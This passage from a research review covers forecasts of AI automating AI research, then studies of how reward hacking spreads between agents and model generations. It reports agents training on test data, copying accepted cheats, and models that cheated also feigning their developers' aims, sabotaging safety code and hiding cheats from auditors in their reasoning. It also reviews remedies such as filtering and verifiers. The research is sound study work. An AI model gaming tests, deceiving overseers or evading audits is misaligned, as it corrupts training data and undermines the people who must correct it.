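When forecasters assumed that highly capable research agents would exist, the two groups' estimates moved close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. Both groups' median estimates of the chance of a much faster pace were still only about one in five. These medians are fragile because there were few participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

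METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this does not settle the question because METR used a different measure and baseline. The last eligible two-year period starts in January 2027.

The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to restrain the effects. This disagreement resembles the one at the workshop about whether research ability carries over to other fields.

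Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups usually agree, and that experts tend to expect more progress when they don't. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, however, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

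### The AI 2027 authors' changing dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors have since moved their own forecasts to both earlier and later dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before the forecast was published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the *AI 2027* group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They estimated that AI's uplift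 to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, as quoted in Second Thoughts.

The dates then moved earlier. Several forecasts concern an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

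Their favourite method extrapolates coding uplift. It assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The gain (uplift minus 1) must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

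| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Arrival of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4, as in Anthropic's poll | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2, near the higher result of METR's second trial | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

The doubling time is also based partly on self-reports from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Errors in the surveys can therefore carry over into the forecasts.

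On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, a new update forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. All its authors agreed on this forecast. Once this milestone is reached, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The update also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

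METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. From it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
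|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match a smaller AI contribution, of 1.2 times, in May.

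The methods give fairly similar dates, but they share evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's data, METR's assessment or staff reports, so an error in one source could affect several dates. The full model's date also comes from the few runs that matched an outcome to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but could not establish why. If Anthropic's pace is at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be much smaller and the case for such a large change much weaker.

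In the early-2026 grading, uplift was far behind the scenario, yet by November the authors believed AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it. Uplift and acceleration are different quantities, but a change this large suggests that agents became much more useful within months or that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

### Work that is harder to check

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Most evaluations of recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily checked results, so extrapolating from them could give dates that are too early.

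Their main evidence comes from CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, open-ended work. Frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Human experts are a stronger check than the AI reviewers in the Red Queen experiments, which disagreed widely with each other about individual papers.

The rejected papers are evidence that those agents could not replace researchers. They are weaker evidence against agents speeding up research, because people can choose the questions and judge the results while agents do most of the other work. Anthropic's progress could double in this way without any agent producing an acceptable paper by itself. The Superhuman AI Researcher forecast requires much more, including good judgement about which research to do. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models and scaffolds, so their results through 2027 should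 help show which view is more accurate.

### What opinion can add

Researchers know some things that logs and benchmarks don't record, such as which experiments they would have skipped without an agent and which results they don't trust. They can also describe a company's secret work without revealing the methods. METR therefore recommends better surveys inside AI companies, with questions about value instead of speed. It suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge an employee's gains more accurately than the employee does.

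People's choices can also test their stated opinions. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical and employers receive most of the benefit. It would like to repeat the question with a real chance that respondents lose access. Within a company, Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by AI with that used for experiments designed mainly by people. This would indicate how far leaders trust agents' research judgement.

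Surveying the same people repeatedly would provide another check. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work a median of 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If the gain over working without AI doubled every five months from March 2026, as Kokotajlo estimated for coding, their work would be about 6.3 times as valuable by March 2027. The two measures differ, since coding is only part of the respondents' work, but their answers in March 2027 would be some evidence of whether uplift is growing as fast as the forecasts assume.

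## How cheating and errors pass between stages

Faults can pass from one model to the next in the same way as gains. Suppose an agent revives an old repository with weak tests, and a repair that fixes nothing passes them. The company adds the attempt to its training data, and the next model learns to take similar shortcuts. That model then writes the tests for the next batch of repositories. If those tests are also weak, more false repairs pass. An honest mistake in a test can start this loop as easily as cheating can. Chen and colleagues list self-confirming loops among the characteristic failures of self-improving systems.

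### False successes in automated research

The rules of PostTrainBench forbid agents from training on the test questions or submitting a model other than the one they were given. Rank and colleagues still flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and then submitted one that the developer had already post-trained.

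The benchmark's AI judge caught these runs by reading each run's code, training scripts and data. Scores alone would not have exposed them, because training on the test questions raises the score. The judge can make mistakes, so the counts are approximate.

Some violations may have been errors. One public dataset labelled its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without identifying them as test questions. In another run, the same agent noted a rule against using an outside model to generate data, but broke it about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the agent's context by then.

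They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

Cheating can also persist within a run. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models each played a long series of text games 20 times. They often needed several games to discover a cheat, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

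### Spread among agents that share work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

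When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

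Cheats spread even after they were rejected, because other agents could still learn from a rejected program how to get past the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too.

The models' weights never changed, so the effect depended on what each agent could see. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid considers it an open question whether an accepted cheat has a lasting effect once it enters training data.

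Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when copying makes cheating more common. They trained small open models until they cheated, then showed their passing programs to other models as examples. With ten examples from one of these sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. While cheats are still rare, their share of all passing programs changes at each handover by a factor of

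R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of example programs an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its success rate when it sees no cheats. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 10%. If u is 80%, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If u is only 30%, R is about 1.7 and cheating spreads.

R is the counterpart of loop gain for cheating. On easy tasks, honest solutions dilute the cheats, but models produce few honest solutions to hard tasks. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks increased from one handover to the next, even after the original source of the cheating was gone. The comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive. This is a problem for training because a model learns most from tasks near the limit of its ability, where honest solutions are scarce.

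### From training data into the next model

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced how cheating passed from one model to others through training data. They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at an arithmetic puzzle in which it could edit both its answer and the test. They kept the 15,599 attempts that passed, of which about 1.2%, fewer than 200, had passed by tampering. They then trained other models to imitate the attempts they had kept, and afterwards trained those models by trial and error with the same weak test.

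Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from practice alone. It first imitated o4-mini's attempts. After that stage it almost never cheated, so a check before practice began would have found almost no cheating, but by the end of practice it cheated on over 96% of the puzzles. The habit also carried over to HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, where cheating rose from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly ever cheated after the same training.

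These cheats were easy to recognise, but some traits pass through data that contains no visible sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those lists later names owls when asked about animals. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

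In the original experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that traits can pass between models with different bases, though usually much more weakly. In one family of small models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model showed the teacher's preference more strongly than any student in the comparison group. Only 19% did when the teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their pre-training data in a different order.

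Self-play meets the original condition because the model trains on its own output, and successive post-trained versions of one base model meet it too. A newly pre-trained model would probably be less exposed. Tang and colleagues mainly studied small models and preferences for animals, so their results don't show how easily a tendency to cheat would pass through a company's far more varied training data.

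### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in coding environments the company used for real training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study's design and reports a replication with open models. In Anthropic's study, the models first learned about three ways to cheat, from their instructions or from synthetic documents added to their training. They then practised on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Six evaluations tested for misbehaviour unrelated to the tasks. Models that had learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research.

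Training a model to imitate cheating can have a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became more likely to sabotage oversight and to deceive people about its tool use after training on 6,000 programs that cheated on their tests.

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, got open models to cheat consistently, but other misbehaviour varied between models and runs. Much of it came from a single scenario, in which a model could frame a colleague to expand its own role. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clear increase in misbehaviour in Llama 3.3 70B.

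In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of coding environments, without telling the models about any cheats beforehand. The models cheated often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but the training did not increase misbehaviour on Anthropic's six evaluations. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents about cheating may lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character.

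Cheating therefore carries over to new tasks more consistently than wider misbehaviour does. Cheating alone is enough to put false successes into the next training set, even if the model never becomes malicious.

### From a cheating model to the next tests

There is much less evidence about what happens when a model that has learned to cheat writes tests for its successor. The sabotage in Anthropic's study is relevant because it affected code meant for safety research. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating can pass from one job to another. When a model that had learned to cheat while writing programs wrote plans for other models, all 13 models they tested produced some cheats. Plans from a model without that training led to almost none. Neither study used tests from a cheating model to train another model.

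*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless fault that lasted through several generations of models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers that mentioned the creatures. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and the training data for GPT-5.5 included many examples. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the personality.

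The goblin case comes closest to a fault traced through a full generation: it includes a flawed reward, contaminated training data and a later model with the same habit. But OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the contaminated data, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from that data. GPT-5.5 also did not pass the fault on by designing a reward for its successor.

No published study appears to have traced cheating from a weak test, through a new model, to the tests that model writes. Khalifa and colleagues traced it from one model to another, but the second model did not make tests or data for a third.

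### What reduces the spread

According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic's study found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means stating in the training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable in that setting. The table includes later results for two of these remedies and for several others.

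| Remedy | What it reduced | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments without the known loopholes | Misbehaviour outside the tasks, in Jose and Stastny | Developers have to find the loopholes |
| A separate AI verifier | Cheats in the final output, sometimes to almost none, in Hu and colleagues | It also rejected correct programs |
| Removing cheats from training data | Cheating after later practice, to almost none, in Khalifa and colleagues | It requires a reliable way to identify cheats |
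| A penalty for tampering during practice | Cheating, to below 20%, in Khalifa and colleagues | It requires a tampering detector throughout practice |
| Inoculation prompting | Misbehaviour outside the tasks, to about the level of models that never cheated, in Jose and Stastny | The model still cheats during training |
| A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance | Copying by teammates, from 96% to 68%, in Vaid | Most agents still copied the cheat |

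Inoculation prompting would not protect the next training set, because the model's false successes would still look like real ones. Its other benefit is uncertain, since Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable effect in their models.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, as intended, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents. Its stated views alone would have suggested that the remedy had worked.

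Filtering looks like the most useful protection for the cycle, because it removes false successes before a model learns from them. After filtering, the model in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment also solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating, more than with any other method they tried. But those puzzles were arithmetic, so a computer could check the answers exactly. Most research code has no such check, and a company that had one could use it as the test from the start.

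Held-out tests can provide part of that check. Vaid recommends labelling a program as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this. Reward hacking fell in the AIDE² experiment, which kept its deciding score private. This suggests that hiding the score may help, but the cause of the fall has not been confirmed.

A verifier also has to be independent of the original test. Most of the verifiers Hu and colleagues tried let through more cheats when shown that a program had passed the test. A company that shows its reviewers the test results may therefore weaken the review.

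Human audit has the least direct evidence. Vaid tested the effect of announcing an audit, not whether a person could find the cheats. OpenAI's staff and users did notice the goblins, but cheats can be harder to see. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the models' written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the cheats for two models and nearly all of them for two others, so an auditor would have to inspect the code as well. An auditor also has to find a fault before the next model learns it. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late for GPT-5.5, and a faster cycle would leave even less time.
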